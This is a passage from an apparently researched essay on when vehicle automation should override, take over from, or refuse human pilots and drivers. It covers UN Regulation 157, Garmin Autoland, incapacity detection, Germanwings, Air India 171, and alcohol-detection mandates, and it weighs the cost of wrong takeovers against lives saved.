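Some drivers with the strong motor also swerved beyond the edge of the road. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that these drivers first resisted the motor, then saw the obstacle and stopped resisting, which left the motor suddenly unopposed. They propose a system that pushes harder when its confidence is higher. That would suit both the Colgan and Lion Air cases, provided the system's confidence comes from independent sensors, so that a single false reading doesn't make it push hard in the wrong direction.

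### What UN Regulation 157 permits

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, allows a car to resist its driver in one situation. The introduction, in a copy published by MarkLines, says the driver can override the system "at any time". To do so by steering, the driver must exceed a reasonable threshold of force and duration, which prevents accidental cancelling. But under paragraph 6.3.5, the effect of a driver's input on any control "may be reduced or suppressed by the system" if it has detected an imminent collision risk "due to this driver input".

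The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s², so the exception applies only to serious and immediate danger. The exception is also optional, so a manufacturer can let the driver overrule the system.

The words "due to this driver input" clearly cover a driver who wakes, grabs the wheel and steers toward a lorry. It is less clear whether they cover a driver who resists a correct swerve around a pedestrian, because the pedestrian caused the original danger and the driver's resistance would bring it back. A manufacturer that wants to suppress such resistance should agree on the interpretation with the approval authority. It should also allow for cases like the swerve away from the braking tanker.

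### Telling a deliberate cancel from a reflex

A stretched muscle resists within about a tenth of a second, before a driver can have judged anything. The timing of resistance is therefore useful evidence of whether it is deliberate, but a designer should combine it with other signs and set the limits from recordings of startled people.

| Evidence | Suggests a deliberate cancel | Suggests a reflex |
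|---|---|---|
| Start of the input | Before the system acted, or after the person had time to look | Almost immediately after the wheel or column moved |
| Duration | Continues or grows | Fades within a moment |
| Direction | Toward a clear path | Back to where the control was |
| Other controls | The person also brakes or presses a cancel button | The person only tightens their grip |
| Attention | Eyes on the road or instruments | Eyes elsewhere until the system acted |

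This evidence concerns intent, and a deliberate cancel can still be a mistake. The Colgan captain kept pulling long after a reflex would have ended. If the person is conscious and well-meaning, the system should normally ride out a reflex but give way to a deliberate input, and resist longer only when independent sensors agree that giving way would cause a crash. Before approving the design, an assessor should also check the following:

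- Does the same input cancel the system in every mode?
- Can the person counter everything the system has already moved, using ordinary force and without turning the system back on?
- What new evidence does the system need before it acts again?
- Can the person see or hear what the system is moving, even with other alarms sounding?
- Did the tests include wrong activations that surprised the participants, with every alarm the fault would cause?

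## Taking over when the crew or driver cannot respond

A person can cancel a wrong override only while they are conscious and can reach the controls. If a pilot passes out from lack of oxygen or a driver has a stroke, the system has to infer the person's condition from indirect evidence, then do their whole job until the vehicle is safe.

### How a system infers incapacity

The simplest evidence that a pilot or driver cannot respond is that they have stopped using the controls. *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, a study for EASA by Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), describes Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor, a rule-based function that monitors the autopilot panel, the display and flight-computer controls and the radio switches. If the pilots use none of them for a set time, it displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE". Inactivity alone is weak evidence, because a pilot in cruise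 may have nothing to do, but an unanswered prompt is stronger evidence.

Airlines similarly train pilots to suspect a problem when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages. But in a 1971 simulator experiment, pilots took 30 seconds to four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated.

A system can also measure a cause of incapacity, such as low cabin pressure. Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air has the same pressure as the cabin air. When it rises too far, the people on board will soon lose consciousness unless they put on oxygen masks. A pressure sensor can detect the danger before anyone collapses, but it can't detect whether the pilots are wearing their masks.

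Cameras can track eyelids, gaze and posture, typically using machine learning to find the face and eyes. Sunglasses, changing light and naturally droopy eyelids can cause errors. Arm movement interferes with wrist heart-rate sensors. Rutten and colleagues conclude that no single instrument detects every kind of incapacity. A very sensitive detector raises many false warnings, while a very selective one may not react until a pilot has been asleep or dead for minutes. European privacy law or pilots' refusal may also rule out medical monitoring.

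UN Regulation 157 requires a car that is driving itself to treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as a blink and a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds.

### How long to wait

Autoland, an emergency system made by the avionics company Garmin, can land a small aircraft by itself. In the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, it displays a message if nobody has touched a Garmin control for 20 minutes, according to King Air Magazine (2023). After another minute, the message turns amber and a chime sounds. If the pilot still does nothing for 30 seconds, the landing sequence begins.

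A simple model can help estimate the drawback of a shorter wait. Suppose a healthy pilot in cruise touches a control at random times, on average once every four minutes. There are then about 15 gaps an hour, and the share longer than T minutes is e^(−T/4). Suppose also that a healthy pilot misses one in 1,000 sequences of prompts.

| Inactivity before the first prompt | Average time between unnecessary prompts | Average time between wrong takeovers | Longest delay before a needed takeover |
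|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14 minutes | 230 hours | 6.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 49 minutes | 810 hours | 11.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 10 hours | 9,900 hours | 21.5 minutes |

Real pilots would probably trigger more prompts than this, because quiet periods cluster in long cruises. Sudden, complete incapacity is far rarer than wrong takeovers at any of the rates in the table. For pilots aged 55 to 64, Rutten and colleagues estimate that it happens between about once in 16 million flight hours and once in a million. Even with the 20-minute wait and the higher estimate of incapacity, wrong takeovers would outnumber justified ones by about 100 to one. This is tolerable only because a healthy pilot can cancel a wrong takeover immediately.

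The risk of waiting depends on what the vehicle does in the meantime. An aircraft on autopilot will usually hold its course safely for 20 minutes, although waiting that long delays treatment for a pilot having a heart attack. A bus whose driver has collapsed may leave the road within seconds.

Loss of cabin pressure also leaves little time. *Autoland in Practice*, an article by the pilot training school BGS, puts useful consciousness at 25,000 feet at three to five minutes. The King Air has a separate trigger for this. If the aircraft is above 20,000 feet and the cabin altitude passes 12,500 feet, the autopilot turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet. Autoland begins only if the crew takes no action for another minute at that altitude. The turn and descent are easy to reverse, so the system can start them on weaker evidence that the crew cannot respond than it needs for a landing.

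### Garmin Autoland, from activation to engine shutdown

Autoland is rule-based and first gained certification in May 2020. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice, and the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describe most of the sequence:

1. **Activation.** A pilot or passenger presses a marked button. The Epic E1000 AX has several around the cabin, according to Ryan (2026), in *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*. Inactivity or a loss of pressure can also start the system. So can erratic flying. If a disoriented pilot keeps fighting the function that limits bank and speed, the autopilot levels the aircraft, and Autoland follows if nobody intervenes.
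2. **Time to cancel.** The system waits up to ten seconds after someone presses the button, or two minutes after an automatic activation, depending on the aircraft.
3. **Radio calls.** It sets the transponder to the emergency code 7700 and sends a mayday on the pilot's last frequency and on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. It normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic.
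4. **Choice of airport.** It ranks airports within 200 nautical miles, or within its remaining endurance if that is less, by factors such as runway length, wind and weather. It needs a published satellite-guided approach and is unlikely to choose an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.
5. **Approach.** It announces its position, runway and expected landing time, and lowers the flaps and landing gear.
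6. **Landing.** It uses satellite positioning and a radio altimeter to touch down, then brakes along the centreline. In the King Air, the engines shut down below 5 knots. The aircraft stays on the runway.

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any point with the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot button on the panel. A frightened passenger might do the same by accident, so the display then shows how to restart it, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Hands Off*. While the system is flying, on-screen instructions tell passengers to keep their hands and feet away from the controls. Passengers can talk to controllers, and the automatic messages pause while they do.

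Autoland does not follow controllers' instructions or TCAS advisories, and it cannot go around if the runway is blocked, so everyone else has to keep out of its way. In a conflict, the other aircraft's TCAS may have to reverse its own advisory, which did not happen at Überlingen. If Autoland loses its satellite signal, it flies straight on and does not attempt a landing until the signal returns. Newer versions avoid airports with announced closures, but not every equipped aircraft has the update.

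The authorities accepted these limits because they assumed that nobody on board could fly the plane. The Air Current reports that Garmin certified Autoland to lower reliability standards than airliners' automatic landing systems. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, argued that a flight that has lost its pilot already has little chance of ending well.

His argument holds only when the crew is incapacitated. An emergency system that lands safely 95% of the time would save 95 of 100 flights that would otherwise crash. If it took over 100 flights whose pilots could have landed without trouble, it would endanger five, and those pilots would have to notice the fault and take over in time. The King Air's flight manual accordingly limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

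### The King Air landing of 20 December 2025

The first use in a real emergency contradicted that assumption, because neither pilot was incapacitated. A King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers left Aspen, Colorado, and landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

The fullest account is a statement by the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*. According to the statement, the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland then engaged automatically. The pilots decided to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could use the Garmin functions only on an "all-or-nothing" basis.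 They monitored the landing and were ready to take over.

Other evidence supports parts of this. A recording of the tower frequency contains the automatic message reporting "pilot incapacitation". Another pilot heard someone report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. Fire officials said nobody needed treatment, according to AOPA. None of this evidence establishes when or why the pilots chose not to cancel.

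The FAA and NTSB gave much less detail. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, that Autoland had activated and that it was investigating. The NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Both statements appear in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Neither agency appears to have published findings by October 2026, so the explanation of the crew's decision still comes from a company with an interest in defending its pilots.

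Because of the false radio message, the tower controller described the King Air as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. Some early news reports also said that a pilot had lost consciousness.

The message was wrong because Autoland cannot distinguish pilots who deliberately leave it alone from pilots who have passed out. Pressing the disconnect button would have shown that the pilots were awake, but it would also have ended the automatic landing. One of the pilots said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice explained that they could not change frequency without cancelling Autoland. Garmin could add a button that lets pilots confirm they are conscious, corrects the message and allows them to tune the radio without cancelling the landing. Until it does, a more accurate message would say that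 the system has activated automatically and that the crew's condition is unknown.

Whether this was a wrong activation is debatable. The descent was clearly justified. The landing was unnecessary if the pilots could fly the aircraft, but they judged that it reduced their risk. The operator relied on the captain's emergency authority under 14 CFR 91.3. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may also use the system.

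*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this remains Autoland's only recorded real-world activation, although more than 2,500 aircraft now have the system. One success in one attempt is weak evidence, since at the usual 95% confidence level the true success rate could be as low as 5%. The case for relying on Autoland therefore still rests on Garmin's test flights and failure analysis.

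### Descending and stopping

Airliners have a more limited form of protection. On the Airbus A350, if the cabin altitude becomes dangerous and the crew does not respond to the warning, a rule-based function makes the autopilot take the aircraft down to breathable air. This gives the pilots a chance to wake up and take over, but the function does not land the aircraft.

A function of this kind might have helped the people on Helios Airways flight 522. In August 2005, the cabin of this Boeing 737 failed to pressurise. Both pilots lost consciousness in the thin air, so neither could take over from the other. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

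An automatic descent also needs to avoid terrain. King Air Magazine notes that Garmin's default level of 15,000 feet is above all the mountains of the continental United States. Mont Blanc is higher, at nearly 15,800 feet. Manufacturers can change the level, so an assessor should check it against the terrain where the aircraft will fly.

A car can stop if its driver does not respond. Several manufacturers sell systems that sound an alarm when the driver stops steering or responding, and may then jolt the brakes to rouse them. If the driver still does not respond, the car switches on its hazard lights, keeps to its lane and brakes to a halt. UN Regulation 157 requires a similar manoeuvre from a car that is driving itself when the driver does not respond to a transition demand, which is a request to take back control. The car normally waits at least ten seconds and then slows at no more than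 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it would travel about 360 metres during the wait and another 160 while braking. The wait is acceptable because the car is still steering and monitoring the road.

An ordinary bus may have nothing to steer it after its driver collapses. Japan's transport ministry issued design guidelines for emergency-stop systems in 2016, and since 2018 Hino has sold coaches with a system that either the driver or a passenger can activate. When a passenger presses a button near the front seats, the coach sounds an alarm and waits a few seconds so that a healthy driver can cancel the stop. Some later models also use a camera to check the driver's face and posture.

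Passengers can detect an unresponsive driver better than the camera can, because they can see him slump and hear that he does not answer, but they have to notice in time. A coach at 80 km/h travels 67 metres during a three-second wait, then needs another 99 metres to stop when braking at 2.5 m/s². Harder braking would shorten that distance but could injure passengers who are standing or not wearing seat belts.

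| System | What starts it | Final state | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner emergency descent | High cabin altitude and no response from the crew | Level flight in breathable air | The fuel runs out if no pilot recovers |
| Garmin Autoland | A button, inactivity, pressure loss or erratic flying | Stopped on a runway | A blocked runway or other aircraft |
| Driver-emergency stop in a car | No response to prompts | Stopped, usually in its lane | Traffic from behind |
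| Emergency stop in a Japanese coach | A button or, in some models, a camera | Stopped, usually in its lane | Drifting off the road, falls on board and traffic from behind |

### When the minimal risk condition is not safe

When a vehicle cannot safely continue its journey, the system tries to bring it to a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. The term means only that the risk should be lower than if the vehicle carried on. A car stopped in a motorway lane at night may be safer than one moving with an unconscious driver, but a lorry can still hit it. Stopping could be the worst choice on a level crossing or in a burning tunnel.

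Pulling over can do more harm than stopping in the lane, and it made an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 much worse. A human-driven car struck a woman on a crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

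Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that the car had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Its software was designed to move the car out of the lane after a minor collision of that kind. A side camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track them as part of a person. The system combined learned components with written rules, and a sensible rule produced the wrong action because the system had misidentified the situation.

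In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. The company estimated that without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving alone would probably not have revealed a fault that rare.

A car that never moved after a crash would avoid this error, but it might block an ambulance or stay beside a fire. It is better for the car to stay still by default after any collision that could have involved a person, until a remote operator or someone at the scene has checked around and under it. It should move sooner only if there is strong evidence that staying put is more dangerous. Its sensors may also be unreliable after an impact, because the crash may have damaged them or left someone outside their field of view.

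### What EASA found about flying with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly a large airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. This depends on detecting when the flying pilot is incapacitated and keeping the aircraft safe until the other can take over. The agency paused this work in June 2025, after it concluded from its research that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025).

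A second pilot woken from rest may need time to become fully alert. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes proposed rest periods of 120 to 150 minutes and cites earlier research suggesting that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The report's simulator experiments did not show that grogginess harmed performance, but few pilots took part. Crews did report difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest.

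A sleeping pilot also cannot catch the other pilot's mistakes. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone made an error in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. An eye-closure detector would not have helped, because the pilot who made the error was awake.

The EASA study found that nobody has yet shown that single-pilot cruise offers equivalent safety. The researchers could not estimate how well some planned systems would work because the manufacturers did not give them details, and better evidence could change the finding. IFALPA cites the study in its case against single-pilot cruise, but goes further than the study by doubting that anyone could ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level.

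By the earlier estimates, a pilot aged 55 to 64 suddenly becomes completely incapacitated between once in 16 million hours and once in a million hours. If the aim is less than one resulting catastrophe in a billion hours, the evidence would have to show that detection and recovery fail in fewer than one in 60 cases at the lower rate, or one in 1,000 at the higher. Partial incapacity makes the task harder, and Rutten and colleagues found no reliable data on how often it happens.

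Autoland does not have to meet that standard in a small aircraft with one pilot, because if that pilot is incapacitated, the alternative is usually a crash. In an airliner, it would replace a second pilot who already prevents most such crashes. An applicant could therefore justify adding an incapacity system to a two-pilot cockpit long before it could justify using the system to replace one of the pilots.

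## Refusing a pilot or driver who is unfit or means harm

Garmin's emergency landing system lets any conscious pilot cancel it, because its designers assumed that a pilot able to press the button is also fit to fly. But a pilot who intends to crash will press the button too, and a drunk driver may believe he can drive. To stop them, a system has to refuse clear commands from someone who is awake, and prevent that person from cancelling the refusal. If the system wrongly classifies someone as unfit or dangerous, that person can't correct the mistake.

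### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was cruising at 38,000 feet from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value it accepts, less than half a minute after the captain left the cockpit and the door closed. The engines went to idle and the aircraft began to descend.

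Over the next four minutes, the co-pilot raised the target speed in steps to 350 knots, the maximum. He did not answer air traffic controllers, the cabin intercom or knocks on the door. The cockpit microphones recorded violent blows on the door starting 96 seconds before impact, and the terrain warning sounded 25 seconds before impact. The autopilot, a rule-based system, followed the co-pilot's settings into a mountainside, and everyone on board died. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot had acted intentionally.

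The door lock also worked as its designers intended. Crew outside can enter an emergency code, which unlocks the door after 15 seconds if nobody in the cockpit responds. But a pilot inside can disable the keypad for five minutes by moving a switch to LOCK, and can repeat this before the time runs out. The designers gave final authority to the person inside because they expected any attacker to be outside.

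A system that monitored the co-pilot's fitness would probably not have detected anything wrong. Examiners had rated his flying above standard, and colleagues who had flown with him in the preceding months reported no concerns. His repeated speed changes would have kept an inactivity timer from going off. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks earlier and recommended hospital treatment, but nobody told the airline or the licensing authority. The BEA therefore made eleven recommendations about medical checks, confidentiality and support for pilots, including those who lose their licence, but did not recommend a system that overrides the pilot.

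### Refusing to descend into terrain

A system that compares the pilot's command with the terrain does not need to judge the pilot's mind. It could intervene at two points.

The computer could first reject the altitude setting. The mountains along the route were thousands of feet higher than the 100 feet he selected, and a terrain database would have shown this. The aircraft was near the Mediterranean coast when the co-pilot changed the setting, so the computer would have had to check the ground ahead as well as the ground below. Rejecting the setting would have stopped the method he used, but he could have disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down by hand.

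An automatic pull-up, like the one on the F-16 but impossible to cancel, would also have worked if the co-pilot had flown by hand. It would have had to start early enough for an airliner to clear rising ground, and it would only have delayed a crash. The co-pilot could have tried again, or kept the door locked until the fuel ran out. To save the passengers, the system would also have needed to land the aircraft or let the captain in. A designer could make the emergency code override the LOCK switch after an automatic pull-up, but then a false terrain alarm during a hijacking could leave the crew unable to keep out a hijacker who had the code.

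Any such system must still allow several legitimate descents:

- **Landing**, including at an airport surrounded by mountains or on a runway missing from the database.
- **An emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure**, down to breathable air or the lowest safe altitude, whichever is higher.
- **A forced landing because of an uncontrollable fire**, when the crew may have to choose a field or the sea.
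- **A glide after both engines fail.** Terrain warnings sounded as a US Airways A320 glided toward the Hudson River in January 2009. A pull-up at the wrong moment could have cost the crew the speed they needed to ditch safely.

The last two are hard to reconcile with a limit that nobody can cancel. The computer can detect that both engines have failed and allow the glide, but a hostile pilot could trigger the same exception by shutting the engines down. A fire on board may leave no clear sign in the data.

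An alert to controllers would have had fewer drawbacks. French radar already received each aircraft's selected altitude, but controllers' screens did not display it. On the Germanwings flight, the controller first queried the descent almost three minutes after the co-pilot changed the selected altitude to 100 feet. He had also selected 100 feet several times on the previous flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, during a descent that controllers had authorised. An alert could have prompted someone to ask why, but it could not have stopped him on the later flight.

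### An autopilot that nobody on board can disconnect

Boeing proposed a much stronger system after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Its engineers applied for a US patent in 2003 and received it in November 2006, under the title *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel of a vehicle*. The proposed system works as follows:

1. A pilot presses a switch, a sensor detects a threat such as force against the cockpit door, or someone on the ground sends a command.
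2. The aircraft disconnects the onboard controls and powers the autopilot through a circuit that nobody on board can reach.
3. The autopilot follows a stored route or instructions from the ground, and lands.
4. Nobody on board can restore manual control during the flight.

Making the system's takeover irreversible removes a reason to threaten the crew. If the captain could cancel it with a password, hijackers would have a reason to torture the captain for the password.

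The system is designed for threats from outside the cockpit, so its triggers fit the Germanwings case poorly. The co-pilot would not have pressed the switch. The blows on the door might have activated the system through a door sensor, although the person trying to break in was probably trying to save the aircraft. Based on the average descent rate of 3,500 feet per minute, the aircraft was still about 5,600 feet above the point of impact at that time, so the system might have saved everyone on board.

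SAFEE, a project funded by the European Commission from 2004 to 2008, combined threat detection in the cabin with a system to steer an aircraft away from terrain and buildings. A second European project, SOFIA, studied how a hijacked aircraft could return and land automatically. Later tests have focused more on incapacitated crews. In 2023, Airbus reported flight tests of DragonFly, a demonstrator on an A350 that could select an airport and fly there if the pilots could not. Boeing has not announced an airliner with its patented system.

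### The case against it

As with the warnings discussed earlier, wrong takeovers would far outnumber justified ones unless the detector were extraordinarily accurate. Suppose that one airline flight in 200 million has a hostile person at the controls, and that the system wrongly takes over one flight in 10 million. For every hostile flight, it would take control of 20 normal ones, whose crews would have no way to help. Even if it saved every hostile flight, the system would kill more people than it saved if more than one in 20 wrong takeovers ended in a crash, assuming equal numbers on board.

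Pilots would also lose their usual ways of handling faults. The Lufthansa crew whose A321 kept pushing its nose down recovered by switching off two air data units. Pilots dealing with electrical smoke cut power to the equipment that may be burning. They can't isolate an autopilot whose power supply is out of their reach, even if the autopilot is the source of the fire.

A remote connection adds another danger. To seize an ordinary airliner, an attacker has to get into the cockpit. If people on the ground can take control, an attacker might instead steal their credentials, compromise their equipment or recruit one of them, and could then threaten many aircraft at once. Encryption protects the link against outsiders but not against an authorised person who means harm. Triggering the takeover alone could cause a disaster if the automatic landing system had a fault or no suitable airport was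 in range.

A system with no remote connection avoids that danger, but it must decide by itself when to take over. An assessor should ask who can trigger the takeover, whether one person can do it alone, and how the designers separated that function from equipment connected to outside networks.

Pilots' unions would reject the proposal, since IFALPA wants crews to be able to disengage any malfunctioning system completely. They also argue that a second pilot can stop one who is unfit or means harm. In October 2023, an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of a Horizon Air jet tried to shut down both engines by pulling their fire handles. The crew stopped him, restrained him and landed safely. He said he had taken hallucinogenic mushrooms two days earlier and had believed he was dreaming.

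After the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, but in 2016 it let them decide based on their own risk assessments. A cabin attendant cannot fly the aircraft but could open the cockpit door. However, this also gives one more person access to the controls, which carries some risk.

### What investigators have established about Air India flight 171

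On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The official account is still the *Preliminary Report* (2025) by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB). About three seconds after the aircraft left the ground at 08:08:39 UTC, the flight recorder registered a change from RUN to CUTOFF on both engines' fuel control switches, one second apart. Both engines lost power as their fuel stopped flowing.

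On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. Investigators have not published which pilot said what, according to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026). The first engine's switch returned to RUN at 08:08:52, according to StratPost's *Timeline*. *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that after both switches had returned to RUN, one engine began to recover, while the other relit but did not recover. A mayday call followed at 08:09:05. Investigators found both switches in the RUN position in the wreckage.

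The switches have a locking feature meant to prevent accidental movement. In 2018 the FAA warned that some Boeing 737s had similar switches installed with this feature disengaged. Air India had not carried out the suggested voluntary inspections. In July 2026, the Indian government told Parliament that tests had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of the crashed aircraft's switch, according to *Air India Crash* (2026). The manufacturer was still examining the thrust control module. Investigators are separately examining possibly defective fuel switches that pilots reported on another Air India 787 in February 2026, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

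None of this establishes why the switches changed position. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) told Parliament that the preliminary report "does not contain any conclusion". On 30 November 2026, a pilots' federation asked investigators to examine a 2022 electrical failure on the same aircraft, but did not claim that it had caused the crash (letter quoted in Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*). The government had told India's Supreme Court on 18 November that the investigation was nearly complete, but Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) gives no date for the final report. A deliberate act, an accidental one and a technical fault would each require a different defence, so this accident is not yet proof that aircraft need protection from their pilots.

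### Should an aircraft block engine shutdown after take-off?

Two earlier cases support a block independently of Air India. In 1987, the captain of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 accidentally shut down both engines shortly after leaving Los Angeles, and the aircraft fell to within several hundred feet of the Pacific before the engines restarted. In February 2015, a TransAsia turboprop lost power in one engine after take-off from Taipei. The crew shut down the working engine, and 43 people died in the crash.

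Pilots rarely need to shut down an engine in the first few seconds of flight. Crews normally climb to at least 400 feet before dealing with an engine fire, because controlling the aircraft comes first. A safety system could therefore block the shutdown of the second engine near the ground if the first was already off and the second was running normally. Airliners must be able to continue a take-off on one engine, so keeping that engine running would normally let the aircraft climb. The system would need only engine data and height to apply this rule without assessing the pilot.

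After both engines fail, the emergency procedure on some Boeing airliners, including the 787, requires the pilot to move both fuel switches to CUTOFF and back to RUN, which resets the engine controls for a restart. A simple block on moving both switches would prevent this. The narrower rule would allow it, but only if the computer recognised that both engines had failed. It might not, because an engine damaged by birds may still turn and produce misleading readings.

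Fires and damage can also require a shutdown that the designers did not expect. If a second engine catches fire after the crew has shut down the first, they may prefer to shut it down too and glide to a runway ahead, even though it still produces thrust. On the ground, crews must cut the fuel before passengers evacuate. If a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was still flying, a system that blocks shutdown in flight could leave an engine running beside the escape slides. A Qantas A380 had a similar problem in Singapore in 2010, when damage from an exploding engine left the crew unable to shut down another engine after landing. It ran for more than two hours while fuel leaked from the wing.

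The designer could leave the fire handles outside the block, since they cut off the fuel by a separate route. Pilots could then still shut down a burning engine, but anyone who meant harm could also shut down a working one, as the Horizon Air passenger tried to do. A block on the switches alone would therefore do little to stop a determined pilot, but it would protect against slips and mistakes, and perhaps against some switch faults, depending on where in the circuit it acted.

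A soft limit is easier to defend. If a pilot tried to shut down a healthy second engine near the ground, the aircraft could keep it running for two seconds, sound an alert and require a second, different action to confirm. The delay would add little danger in a fire and would give a pilot who had moved the wrong switch a chance to notice. Before approving even this, an assessor should see tests with damaged engines, failed height sensors and a restart after losing both engines.

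### Cars that detect drunk drivers

In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, the US Congress told NHTSA to require new passenger vehicles to have technology that prevents or limits driving by impaired people. The system may monitor how the person drives, measure whether their blood alcohol exceeds the legal limit, or do both. It must work passively, so the driver doesn't have to blow into a tube. The law does not require a remote shutoff switch for the police, although some opponents have claimed it does.

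The law required a final rule by November 2024, with compliance two to three years later. NHTSA asked for comments and data in January 2024, before drafting a proposal, and then missed the deadline. In January 2026, the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block funding for the mandate, so NHTSA still had to write the rule, but carmakers still had no standard to build to. They should check NHTSA's current schedule for the rule before committing to a design.

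Researchers have worked on two kinds of alcohol sensor. One draws in cabin air and compares the alcohol with the carbon dioxide in the driver's breath. The other shines infrared light through the skin of a fingertip, for example when the driver presses the start button. A breath sensor must distinguish the driver's breath from that of a drunk passenger. Cameras and steering data can be used to detect the effects of drugs and fatigue as well as alcohol, typically with machine-learned components, but illness or an unfamiliar car can also make someone drive badly.

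To see how accurate the system must be, suppose Americans make 600 million car trips a day, and the driver is over the legal limit on one in 1,000 of them. If every car had the system and it wrongly refused one in 1,000 of the 599.4 million trips by drivers within the limit, **it would wrongly stop about 599,000 trips a day**. If it also caught 95% of drivers over the limit, it would correctly stop 570,000 trips, so slightly more than half of all refusals would be wrong. Reducing the rate of wrong refusals to one in a million would leave about 600 a day.

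Congress cited an estimate that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year, or about 26 a day. At 599,000 wrong refusals a day, the system would make roughly 23,000 for each life saved. Most would cause only delay, but some would strand people fleeing a wildfire or a violent partner. If one wrong refusal in 23,000 led to a death, the system would save no lives overall.

Some people would also be wrongly refused more often than others. If the system wrongly refused one trip in 1,000 at random, someone who makes two or three trips a day would be refused about once a year. But if a medical condition or the shape of a person's eyelids causes the sensor to misread them, it might refuse the same person every morning. A second test would help with random errors but not with these. Raising the alcohol threshold would reduce refusals of people near the legal limit, but it would also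 allow some drunk people to drive.

Ignition interlocks are easier to justify. Courts and licensing authorities already require them for many convicted drunk drivers, who have a known history, like the repeat speeders whose cars are fitted with speed limiters. The driver also blows directly into the device, which gives a better sample. Many interlocks require further breath tests during the trip. If the driver fails one, the device records the failure and may sound the horn, but it does not switch off the engine in traffic.

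A passive system should likewise make its main decision before the car moves. Refusing to start leaves the car parked, which is usually safe, whereas cutting power on a motorway creates a new danger. A driver who is wrongly refused needs a quick retest and an emergency start, limited perhaps to a few uses a year and to reduced speed. A drunk driver could misuse the emergency start, but strictly limiting its use would keep most of the system's benefit.

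### Refusing one act or removing all control

These proposals require very different evidence. To refuse an altitude below the mountains ahead, a computer needs accurate data on the terrain and the aircraft's position. It does not have to determine whether the pilot is hostile, confused or has turned the wrong knob. To take away all control, it must determine that nobody on board should fly, and then fly the rest of the journey better than they could.

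| What the system refuses | What it must know | What the person can still do | Cost of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autopilot altitude below terrain | The route and the ground ahead | Fly by hand | Usually a short delay |
| Shutdown of a healthy second engine near the ground | Engine condition and height | Confirm, or use the fire handle | A few seconds with a damaged engine running |
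| Starting a car with an impaired driver | The driver's alcohol level or behaviour | Retest, use the emergency start or find another ride | Delay, or being stranded in danger |
| All control of an airliner | That nobody on board can be trusted, and how to land safely | Nothing | Possibly everyone on board |

A designer can justify a system that refuses a single act if that act has almost no legitimate use in conditions the sensors can recognise reliably, and if the person still has another way to reach safety. The refusal should end when those conditions end. A determined pilot could still crash in other ways, so airlines also need medical support for pilots, a second person in the cockpit and controllers who can see unusual settings. An applicant who wants to prevent those crashes too by removing all of the pilot's control would have to show that wrong takeovers, remote attacks and faults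 the crew could no longer correct would together kill fewer people than hostile pilots do.

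## Acting against passengers' wishes or at their risk

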